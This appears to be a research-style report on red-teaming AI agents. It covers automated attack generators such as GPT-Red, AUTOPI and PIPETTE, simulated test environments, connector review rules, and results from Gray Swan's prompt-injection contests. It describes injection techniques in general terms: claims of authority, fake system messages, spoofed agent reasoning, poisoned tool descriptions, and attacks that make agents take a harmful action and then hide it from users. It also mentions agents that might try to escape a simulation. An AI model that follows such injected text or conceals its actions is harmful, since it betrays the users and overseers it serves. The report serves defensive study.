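The system first has a language model list what each tool requires, what it does and what harm it could cause. It then draws an arrow from one tool to another if using the first could make the second possible. For example, an agent has to create a document before sharing it. The graph has 29,367 arrows, which connect only about 3.5% of the possible ordered pairs of tools.

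To build a test, X-AgentRed picks a type of harm and a tool that could cause it, then follows the arrows backwards to find a sequence that leads there. The language model writes a harmless user request and a situation in which following this sequence could cause harm. If harm occurs, the system swaps in neighbouring tools to look for variations. If the agent gets stuck, the system adds the missing steps.

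Jung and colleagues compared this with two other automated methods. STAC builds harmful chains out of tool calls that look harmless individually, while TRACE splits a harmful task into smaller ones and keeps revising its prompts. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four agents:

| Method | Successful scenarios out of 1,000 | Average share of tools used | Distinct tools per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
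| X-AgentRed | 192 | 41.5% | 13.1 |
| STAC | 105 | 13.9% | 4.6 |
| TRACE | 27 | 23.7% | 2.0 |

X-AgentRed covered 2.99 times as many distinct tools as STAC and 1.84 times as many as TRACE, where each figure is the average of the ratios for the four agents. It also found more harm, so covering more tools did not make it less successful in this experiment.

Some of the extra breadth may come from longer episodes, which give an agent more chances to use different tools. Jung and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and did not give the three methods equal compute. The success rate depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 19.6% per scenario when two language models had to agree that harm had occurred, and it would have been 50.0% if either model's verdict had been enough.

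Even the broadest search left more than half of the tools unused by the average agent, and a tool counted as covered after a single call. The simulation was also small compared with the registry, and its tools stayed the same throughout. In a real product, the system would have to update the graph whenever a tool was added or modified, which Jung and colleagues note would require additional computation.

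### Building somewhere to test

A red team can't safely attack real bank accounts or strangers' inboxes, so it needs simulated ones. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes over 50 simulated environments, among them versions of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Testers can reset each environment to a chosen state, plant an attack and then check what the agent changed. A judge can look directly for an unauthorised payment instead of relying on the agent's report of what it did.

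DTap includes 6,682 tasks across 14 domains, and 3,876 of the tasks are attacks. Agents built with Google's development kit failed in 55.7% of the tasks where a third party planted the attack. Injections in tools and skills succeeded more often than injections in the content agents read, such as emails. This suggests that agents trust their own tools too much, and that a red team that plants injections only in emails may make a product look safer than it is. Agents were also easier to attack through email, messaging and calendar services than through financial ones, so a good result with PayPal would be weak evidence that an agent is safe with Gmail.

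Chen and colleagues report that the project took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months and used \$120,000 in API credits. That is about 320 hours for each of the 50 environments, although this includes time spent writing tasks and attacks. At that rate, imitating 1% of the servers in the official registry would take around 69,000 hours.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that building environments first is too expensive and limits testers to applications that someone has already imitated. Its system starts with a task and an attack, then generates only the files and web pages the task needs. For a task involving an inbox, for example, it creates a page that looks like an email service and a small program that records what the agent sends.

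AutoRedClaw tests personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that keeps its instructions, memories and skills in files. Some tests check whether an attacker can get a malicious instruction into those files. Others start with the instruction already there and check whether the agent acts on it. The system discards cases that can't produce a valid result, such as when the agent would never encounter the attack or the harm already exists at the start.

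Li and colleagues put the cost of generating each successful attack at no more than \$0.10. They measure breadth by counting how many of 108 pairs the attacks cover, where each pair combines one of nine types of harm with one of twelve attack strategies. The first 500 successful attacks covered more than 95 pairs when the attacker's instruction was already in the agent's files and more than 65 when the attacker first had to get it there. The final benchmark's 330 cases cover 100 pairs.

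These figures describe a different kind of breadth from X-AgentRed's. A set of tests could cover all 108 pairs using only email. AutoRedClaw gives agents a browser and a command line instead of MCP tools, because Li and colleagues think such agents usually work that way. Its results therefore provide little evidence about poisoned tool descriptions. The generated pages may also lack features of the real service that an attacker could exploit, and testing an expensive agent would add to the cost.

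On GPT-5.4, attacks that tried to plant an instruction succeeded in 64.7% of AutoRedClaw's cases, compared with 40.0% of DTap's attacks. Both projects developed their attacks with feedback from an agent, so neither rate estimates how often an ordinary attack would succeed. AutoRedClaw's higher rate shows that environments that take few resources to generate can produce difficult tests, but not that they cover more of a real product.

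### What developers can do to limit the surface

A developer doesn't have to test every connector if it can restrict which ones the agent uses and what they can do. One option is to review connectors before listing them. Under Anthropic's published criteria, an automated scan checks every connector submitted to its directory against its policies. Those that pass are listed with a "Community" label by default, and users see a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed them in depth. Anthropic may select especially useful connectors for a slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers test that each tool works.

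The criteria apply to connectors with either label:

| Area | What Anthropic requires |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | Separate tools for each, with labels for tools that only read and tools that modify or delete |
| Descriptions | An accurate account of the tool, with no hidden instructions or attempts to control the agent's other behaviour |
| Data | No collection of conversation data beyond what the tool needs |
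| Prohibited uses | No transfers of money or other financial assets, and no image, video or audio generation by AI models |

These rules exclude some dangerous designs, such as a tool that can both look up and delete a record. But a scan can miss a well-disguised injection, and checking that a tool works doesn't show whether it can withstand an attack. Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, an older help page, describes the directory as a place to find servers "that Anthropic has reviewed", which a reader could easily take to mean more than an automated scan.

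Reviewing connectors individually also wouldn't catch the billing leak, because every tool involved worked as intended. ClawHub's checks have a similar limit. According to *SkillProbe*, the marketplace scans skills one at a time, and only after publication, for known malware, exposed passwords and explicit injections.

Anthropic's directory policy (2026) provides for ongoing review as well as an initial one. Kraishan suggests that the client could also check for changes itself, by recording a server's host and package fingerprint on first use and warning the user if either changes. Since most changes are routine, users might learn to dismiss the warnings.

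*ProbeID* (2026) describes a stricter check that compares a tool's current responses with those it gave when the developer approved it. In an experiment with 16 tasks, the check reduced the share of corrupted tool calls after a rug pull from 6.3% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only nine tasks, compared with 15 without the check.

A developer can also turn outside tools off by default or let a company's administrators choose a short list. With 20 connectors, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, down from 1.7 trillion. OpenAI restricted permissions instead, launching ChatGPT agent with read-only connectors. Limiting tools or permissions makes the product less useful, and customers who need private tools will press the developer to allow custom connectors, which Anthropic permits without review.

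Rules that apply to any tool are more promising because they don't require a complete list. A rule that the agent must ask before sending customer records outside the company covers the billing leak whether the agent uses Slack or a service that doesn't exist yet. A red team can test such a rule with a few imitation tools. The safeguard must detect that the channel has outside members and act before the message goes out. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused the request. They recommend controls outside the model because instructions in its prompt gave limited protection.

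Anthropic already applies a general rule of this kind. Claude always asks for confirmation before using a tool labelled destructive, but it can use one labelled read-only without asking each time. The connector's developer supplies those labels. If a tool labelled read-only deletes files, Claude might run it without asking, so a red team testing the confirmation rule should include tools with false labels.

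## Automated attackers: more attempts, but how many different ones

A program can attack an agent far more often than people can, but a million attempts may all rely on the same few techniques. The larger invented agent had 9.18 million combinations of configuration and technique. An automated attacker that uses only one of the 34 techniques in the PIAtlas taxonomy can test at most 2.9% of them, however long it runs.

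OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. Since then, researchers have used much more computing power to train models to attack agents, and some have begun to measure how varied their attacks are.

### How an attacker model learns

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe how two leading methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompt injections. Training repeats one cycle many times:

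1. The attacker model receives a goal, such as making an email agent forward a file to a stranger.
2. It writes a group of candidate injections, say eight.
3. The training system plants each candidate in something an agent reads during an ordinary task, then runs the agent.
4. A program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, and gives the candidate a reward of 1 or 0.
5. The system adjusts the attacker so that it becomes more likely to write the candidates that scored above the group's average and less likely to write the others.

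The size of each adjustment depends on a quantity called the advantage,

$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r$ is the candidate's reward, $\mu$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If two of the eight candidates succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

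### Why rewarding success leads to mode collapse

Suppose an attacker can use two techniques. Claiming to be the user's boss works in 50% of attempts, and switching to another language works in 40%. If the attacker divides its attempts evenly between them, it succeeds 45% of the time, but if it always claims to be the boss, it succeeds 50%. Training that rewards only success therefore pushes the attacker to stop switching languages, even though the agent is nearly as vulnerable to that technique.

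The attacker settles on a few methods that work and stops looking for others, which researchers call mode collapse. This can happen even when two techniques work equally well. If one happens to succeed more often in the first few groups, the attacker will use it more, collect more rewards with it, and so use it even more. A technique that needs several rounds of refinement before it works is especially disadvantaged, because all its early versions fail.

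Mode collapse can be a problem when developers use successful attacks to train the next model to resist them, because a model trained on 7,000 versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick. It may not matter much to a developer who only wants to know whether anyone can hijack an agent, since one working attack shows that someone can.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker model that it uses only internally. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that training the model took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. They call this training run the largest documented for safety.

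An attacker needs many scenarios to practise on. Wallace and colleagues made them from OpenAI's large collection of existing tasks for training its models in skills such as browsing, coding and working with connectors. They interrupted the agent partway through a task and let GPT-Red edit one thing the agent was about to read, such as the body of an email, part of a web page or a tool's reply. GPT-Red couldn't edit anything privileged, such as the file where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. Converting existing tasks probably saved a lot of work, given that the DTap project spent about 320 hours on each of its simulated environments.

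GPT-Red could also practise within each scenario by drafting an attack, trying it on the target agent (the defender), seeing what the defender did and revising the draft. Sometimes it could also see how likely the defender had been to write each word, which would help it recognise an attack that had nearly worked. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, revising attacks this way worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

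GPT-Red then submitted a final attack. Automated checks gave it no reward if it had broken the rules, for example by editing something a real attacker couldn't reach. For jailbreaks, the checks also rejected requests that already contained the prohibited content and only asked for a translation. Without that rule, GPT-Red could have earned rewards for replies that contained nothing new, much like the translated replies that inflated one method's success rate in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

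The defenders were learning too, in an arrangement called self-play. Each was rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so attacks that had worked would stop working and GPT-Red would have to find new ones. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recover when the attacker found another. Early attacks told the agent to ignore its instructions, while later ones included text that imitated the agent's own reasoning, a form of structural spoofing.

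### GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest in which people had tried to hijack agents. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the system found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red teamers.

Part of this lead comes from practicing on the defender. An ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as the human red teamers when it had to write an attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test its drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. On a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

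Wallace and colleagues warn that the contest result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Its coverage is limited because it varies only the text of an attack, while someone else chooses the task, where the text goes and the goal. If nobody builds a scenario in which the agent pays an invoice, GPT-Red won't attack invoice payments.

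The same division of labour appears in OpenAI's test on a real product, an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent, a simulated copy to practise on and three goals. By pretending to be a trusted administrator, GPT-Red achieved all three on the real agent: getting it to cut the price of an expensive item to \$0.50, to order an item worth over \$100 and offer it for \$0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. Finding text that worked on a live system after practising only on a copy is impressive, but people had chosen the goals.

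### Training against many defenders

When GPT-Red's developers ran preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, a problem called mode collapse. Keeping the defender fixed while the attacker trained also made collapse more likely.

To fix this, they trained the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack. If one defender ignores fake system messages and another ignores claims of authority, an attacker that always uses the same technique will keep failing against one of them. It gets more reward by finding each defender's weakness.

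To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had tailored them. But this is only modest evidence of variety, because an attack can also fail on a different model for small reasons, such as unlucky wording. They judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks mainly by reading them and give no count of the techniques it used, so its technique coverage is unknown, even though its success rate is very high.

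### How well GPT-5.6 resisted the attacks

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on injections that GPT-Red had written. To test whether the model had learned more than those particular examples, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and every scenario in which the agent wrote code.

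GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on these held-out tests, and its highest score was 89%. Nearly half of the attacks may have succeeded in the hardest test. The tests were deliberately difficult, however, and Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors and ambiguous cases sometimes keep any model from reaching 100%.

The improvement was largest for techniques that the automated attackers had already found. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of direct injections that imitated the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI can apparently fix a weakness very well once its attacker finds it, so it is even more important to know which weaknesses the attacker misses.

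OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, without the safeguards a real product would have. Fewer than 4% of the attempts succeeded. At a 4% success rate, 15 independent attempts would still have a 46% chance of at least one success. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks. If GPT-Red never uses some technique, those attacks don't train GPT-5.6 to resist it, and testing with GPT-Red won't reveal any resulting weakness.

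The contest provided a more independent check. OpenAI replayed the contest's human-written attacks against GPT-5.6 and, after staff corrected one grading error, found that all of them had failed. But the participants had written these attacks for earlier models and couldn't revise them for GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has also had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than in other areas, and they plan to expand its training in all three.

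### More successful attacks, but a weaker defence

He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that finds more successful injections also provides better training data. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 tasks. Each task paired a user's goal with an attacker's goal.

PISmith looked much stronger than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B. It hijacked the agent at least once in 385 tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 187 tasks and collected 4,282.

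He and colleagues then trained fresh copies of each model on one collection or the other and attacked them in 40 new tasks. They used three attack methods that had played no part in the training, two of which could make about 250 attempts at each task. For each retrained model, they reported the result of whichever method worked best:

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
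|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good examples | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying good examples | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

In the first row, the model trained on the larger collection was much easier to hijack, but the test was small. If two equally robust models each had a 37.5% chance of being hijacked in any task, a gap of eight or more tasks would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and one of them is in the opposite direction. The experiment shows that a bigger collection doesn't reliably produce a more robust model, but it isn't strong evidence that it makes a model worse.

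Training Llama-8B to copy good examples led to low attack success rates, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed with no attacker present from 40% to about 16%. An agent that does less gives an attacker fewer opportunities, so a developer who looks only at the attack success rate could mistake a less useful agent for a safer one.

Damianakis and Psounis cite another experiment that supports this conclusion. Researchers added injections to a model's training, most of them based on only two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis also cite research on jailbreaks in which training sets of the same size protected a model better when they covered a wider range of attack skills.

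### Looking for repeated strategies

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had mostly applied the same few strategies to more tasks. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They then converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

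They then used a technique called dictionary learning to find a small set of basic strategies from which all the descriptions could be approximately rebuilt. Given a dictionary $D$ of these strategies and the embedding $x$ of a new description, the method looks for the weights $\gamma$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-D\gamma\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\gamma\rVert_1.$$

The first term is large when the combined strategies match the description poorly. The second penalises large weights, so the method tends to use only a few strategies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. A language model then scores how well the chosen strategies explain the new attack, from 0 for an attack that the dictionary can't explain to 1 for one that it explains fully.

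He and colleagues built a new dictionary every 25 training steps and scored it on ChatInject, a family of attacks that neither attacker had used. If an attacker had kept discovering relevant strategies, its dictionaries should have explained these attacks increasingly well. But RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stayed flat or drifted downward after the first two dictionaries. Most of the later successes apparently added little that was new.

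He and colleagues then used the score to train their own attacker, PIPETTE. Besides the usual reward for success, it earned an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-E),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $E$ is the explanation score. A failed attack earned nothing extra, so PIPETTE couldn't profit from strange text that didn't work. A successful attack earned little extra if it used a familiar strategy. The system rebuilt the dictionary regularly, because otherwise PIPETTE could have found one new strategy and kept collecting the extra reward for it.

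PIPETTE's dictionary eventually scored about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B. After a full programme of attack and retraining, adaptive attackers hijacked the three models tested in 0% to 10% of tasks, and the models stayed about as useful as before. This is encouraging, but He and colleagues also changed how the defending models learned, so we can't tell how much the variety of attacks contributed by itself.

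### Searching through a taxonomy

AUTOPI, Damianakis and Psounis's automated attacker, gets its variety from a list of techniques instead of a reward. For each scenario, it starts with a standard injection, then has a language model write one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in its version of PIAtlas. If one of these fails, the same model diagnoses the failure and writes up to three variations of the same sub-technique. AUTOPI needs no training and can make up to 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario.

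Damianakis and Psounis compared AUTOPI with three recent attackers on AgentDojo, using an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies, Climbing the Hill uses reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo has a language model improve its injections step by step. The "refinement only" version of AUTOPI skips the taxonomy and just reworks the standard injection. Technique coverage here is the share of the 34 techniques that worked at least once:

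| Attacker | Technique coverage | Scenarios hijacked | GPU-seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, full search | 91% (31) | 42.9% | 0.6 |
| AUTOPI, refinement only | 59% (20) | 68.2% | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 65% (22) | 57.3% | 14.5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 62% (21) | 84.1% | At least 4.7 |
| AutoDojo | 62% (21) | 62.2%, without the hardest group of tasks | 2.9 |

The computing totals include training. The hijacking rates compare attackers that used roughly equal amounts of computing, except AutoDojo, which used about three times as much. The coverage figures come from longer runs, in which every rival had more computing than that equal amount.

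Climbing the Hill hijacked about twice as many scenarios as AUTOPI's full search but used ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. Climbing the Hill would tell a developer more about how often a capable attacker succeeds, but AUTOPI would be more useful for finding different weaknesses.

The same trade-off appears between two versions of AUTOPI, so it doesn't come only from differences between research groups' software. With 529 attempts per scenario, refining the standard injection hijacked 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the full search hijacked 42.9% using 31. Refinement found all 20 of its techniques within the first 100 attempts, by which point the full search had found 24 of its 31.

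AUTOPI's lead in coverage is smaller than it appears in the table. When Damianakis and Psounis compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker, AUTOPI's contained 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner's 20.4. AUTOPI also missed three techniques that at least one other attacker used successfully, so a developer who can afford to run more than one attacker would benefit from doing so.

The other tests were less conclusive. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, AUTOPI hijacked six of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill five each, and the standard injection alone four. On a second benchmark, with only 41 scenarios, samples of eight successes contained 8.8 techniques for AUTOPI and 16.9 for PIMiner, whose longer injections tended to combine several techniques.

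AUTOPI's cost is low partly because its target was a fairly small open model. The full search took about 305,400 attempts and 96 GPU-hours. The same number of 15-minute episodes with GPT-6 Astra would cost about \$1.1 million under the earlier assumptions. AUTOPI also tries only one sub-technique at a time, although real attackers often combine them. There are 8,646 pairs and 374,660 sets of three, so trying every combination would soon become unaffordable even with a cheap target.

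In their experiments, Damianakis and Psounis showed that a broad search can find more kinds of attack. They did not train a model on AUTOPI's attacks, so their results don't show that such training would make a model more robust.

### Google's reward for new techniques

Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system to attack its Gemini models because searching for vulnerabilities by hand was slow and inefficient, especially when the models changed quickly. By April 2026, Google was combining the system's results in a central catalogue with tests by human experts, reports from its vulnerability reward programme and attacks that others had disclosed publicly. This offers some protection against mode collapse, because people can add attacks that the automated system would never have tried.

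Google now rewards its automated attacker for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model rather than rewording old ones, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). This directly targets the cause of mode collapse. But Damianakis and Psounis say Google hasn't published its list of strategies or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't tell how well the new reward works.

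### How to tell whether two attacks are different

An attacker rewarded for variety can learn to exploit whatever measure of variety its developers choose. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding injections that differed in wording or embeddings. According to He and colleagues, the attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text at the beginning, while keeping the same strategy. PISmith instead encourages its attacker to vary its choice of words, but reduces this encouragement once the attacker succeeds often enough.

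Differences in wording can mislead even when nobody is exploiting them. One injection might claim to come from the finance director and ask for a payment, while another claims to come from the head of IT and asks for a password. They share very few words, but both rely on a claim of authority. Two injections that ask for the same payment to the same account may share many words and still use different techniques.

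Damianakis and Psounis tried to reduce this problem by replacing names, account numbers and the attacker's request with placeholders before comparing embeddings. The ranking still depended on the embedding model. AUTOPI's injections were slightly further apart on average than PIMiner's with one model, but closer together with another.

A taxonomy is harder to exploit in this way, because changing capital letters doesn't turn one technique into another. But techniques missing from the taxonomy don't count towards coverage, and broad classes can hide real discoveries. For instance, fake system messages and imitations of the agent's reasoning are both structural spoofing. An attacker that already used fake system messages would gain no class-level coverage by discovering imitations of reasoning, even though these almost always worked against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's test.

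Scoring can also be circular when an attacker writes its injections from the same taxonomy that researchers use to score them. To guard against this, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label each successful injection without telling it which attacker had produced it. Of the successful injections from AUTOPI's first pass through the taxonomy, 73% contained the intended sub-technique, so counting the techniques AUTOPI had meant to use would have been less accurate.

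The dictionary from He and colleagues needs no list of techniques in advance, but it depends on language models to describe the attacks and grade the explanations. They also trained PIPETTE on the same kind of score they later used to compare it with competing methods. They reported the dictionaries' scores on only one unseen family of attacks, so an attacker that happened to find that family's main strategy would look more varied than one that found several other strategies.

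Perhaps the most useful test is to train a model on the attacks and then check whether it resists attackers that weren't used in the training. This measures the benefit a developer wants from variety, and an attacker can't do well on it merely by rewording its injections. However, every comparison requires training another model. With only 40 tasks, the test may not distinguish a real improvement from luck, and the result depends on which new attackers the testers choose.

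These measures all concern how an attack is written, not how many situations the attacker tried it in. Systems such as ASPIRE and X-AgentRed also vary the environment or the sequence of tools, but they can search only services that somebody has already simulated.

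## Public contests and bug bounties

A developer can also get more varied attacks by recruiting more people. In a public contest, anyone may attack a fixed list of targets for a few weeks, and the most successful attackers win prizes. A bug bounty usually runs for longer and pays only for reports that meet the developer's conditions. Both attract people the developer would not have thought to hire. Gray Swan, the company that ran the biological jailbreak campaign on GPT-5, has held contests since 2024, and the top attacker in the early ones was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

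### 1.8 million attempts on 44 scenarios

Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a month-long contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, a pharmaceutical sales agent could not legally charge more than \$35 a vial for insulin, and attackers tried to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at \$350 or more each. In another, a shopping agent had been told that its user was 14, and attackers tried to make it buy a gun. Participants saw the results immediately and could revise their attacks.

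If they had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced

$$\frac{1{,}800{,}000}{22\times 44}\approx 1{,}860$$

attempts in each scenario. The same number of attempts could have tested all 270,000 configurations of the larger invented agent more than six times each. The contest instead went deep on a short list. The real spread was uneven, because Gray Swan released the scenarios in four weekly waves and added one model, OpenAI's o3, late in the contest.

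With that much effort, attackers eventually got every model to fail on every kind of harmful behaviour in the contest. Their success rate was about 3.4% per attempt. Zou and colleagues instead divide successes by user sessions, which gives 12.7%, and they separate direct attacks, typed into the chat, from indirect ones:

| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
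| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| An objective that conflicts with the agent's rules | 7.0% | Not reported |

For prohibited actions, indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones, although some of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios.

### A contest in which the agent had to hide the attack

A later Gray Swan contest used only indirect injections. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for \$40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). OpenAI later rebuilt this contest to compare GPT-Red with people, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

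Agents called tools in 18 of the contest's 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a computer through its screen in 8. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then concealed it from the user. For example, an attacker might plant text in a marketing email to make an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The 8,648 successful attacks were spread very unevenly between models. These are some of the success rates per attempt:

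| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

The requirement to conceal the attack lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the required conditions in only about half of those.

Even the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is less reassuring when counted by scenario. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on the model, or roughly 320 per scenario, and succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues report. A red team that made only five attempts per scenario might easily have reported no successes.

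The average success rate also varied by setting, from 4.8% for tool use to 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they came from transcripts of real coding sessions, which probably resembled the models' safety training. Most models were easiest to attack in tool use, but Claude Opus 4.5 was easier to attack in computer use.

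For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of attacks that worked. But they may not have kept finding new weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attacker could score again by changing a few words in a successful injection.

The rules made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in reality. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Gray Swan had also asked vendors to switch off their external filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on an agent's single-turn vulnerability. That seems too strong, because the rates average over people of very different skill, and one expert with a good method could succeed much more often.

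CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers succeeded against every model, but that the models differed sharply in security and the more capable ones weren't always more secure. Contest results could therefore help customers choose a model for an agent. CAISI also considers contests especially useful for testing models that already resist well-known attacks, since participants keep inventing new ones. It plans to use the contest data to improve its own tests.

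### Attacks that work on more than one model

Testers can reuse an attack that works on several models instead of starting again with every product. Zou and colleagues found that attacks often transfer between models. Those that beat the most resistant models in the spring contest tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses.

Some attacks also worked in many scenarios. Zou and colleagues describe one template in which an attacker only has to replace a placeholder with the harmful request. It succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. They also replayed a selection of 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after a single attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all of them after ten.

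Dziemian and colleagues tested transfer more systematically by replaying 2,679 successful attacks from the later contest on every model that could run them. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally beaten:

| Model the attacks came from | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
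| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

A developer with little time could therefore learn a lot by replaying the few attacks that have beaten the most resistant models. Relying on attacks collected from weak models could be badly misleading. Someone who tested Claude Opus 4.5 with only the 276 attacks collected from Qwen3 VL would have seen no successes, even though contestants beat Opus in 13 scenarios.

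The same problem affects averages over a mixed collection. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time across all 2,679 replayed attacks, but only 44 of those attacks had come from contestants who beat it. Including more such attacks would have raised the average.

Transfer may also be less common than these figures suggest. During the contest, participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, so some of the collected attacks had already worked on several models. Dziemian and colleagues also ran each attack only once per model, although many attacks don't work every time.

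Attacks that transfer between models may not transfer between settings. The most successful strategies in coding scenarios mostly differed from those in tool use or computer use, so a developer who replays only attacks from coding contests can't assume that those attacks will test an email agent properly.

### The 2026 relaunch

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with a new indirect-injection contest. Kahn reports a prize fund of \$300,000, more than the two earlier contests paid out combined. The sponsors were Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

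Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the public contest uses only models with guardrails. It isn't clear whether the guardrails include the external filters that vendors switched off for the earlier contest. The company tests some models without guardrails in private contests, where it vets the participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. An agent given an attacker's tools might try to escape the simulation, so Gray Swan monitors the agents for signs of this and bars participants who let one misbehave unattended.

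Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. When the contests started in September 2024, participants could beat some chatbots within minutes and the best-defended ones usually within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, since participants may have to create a web page or forum post for the agent to find. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to keep people involved.

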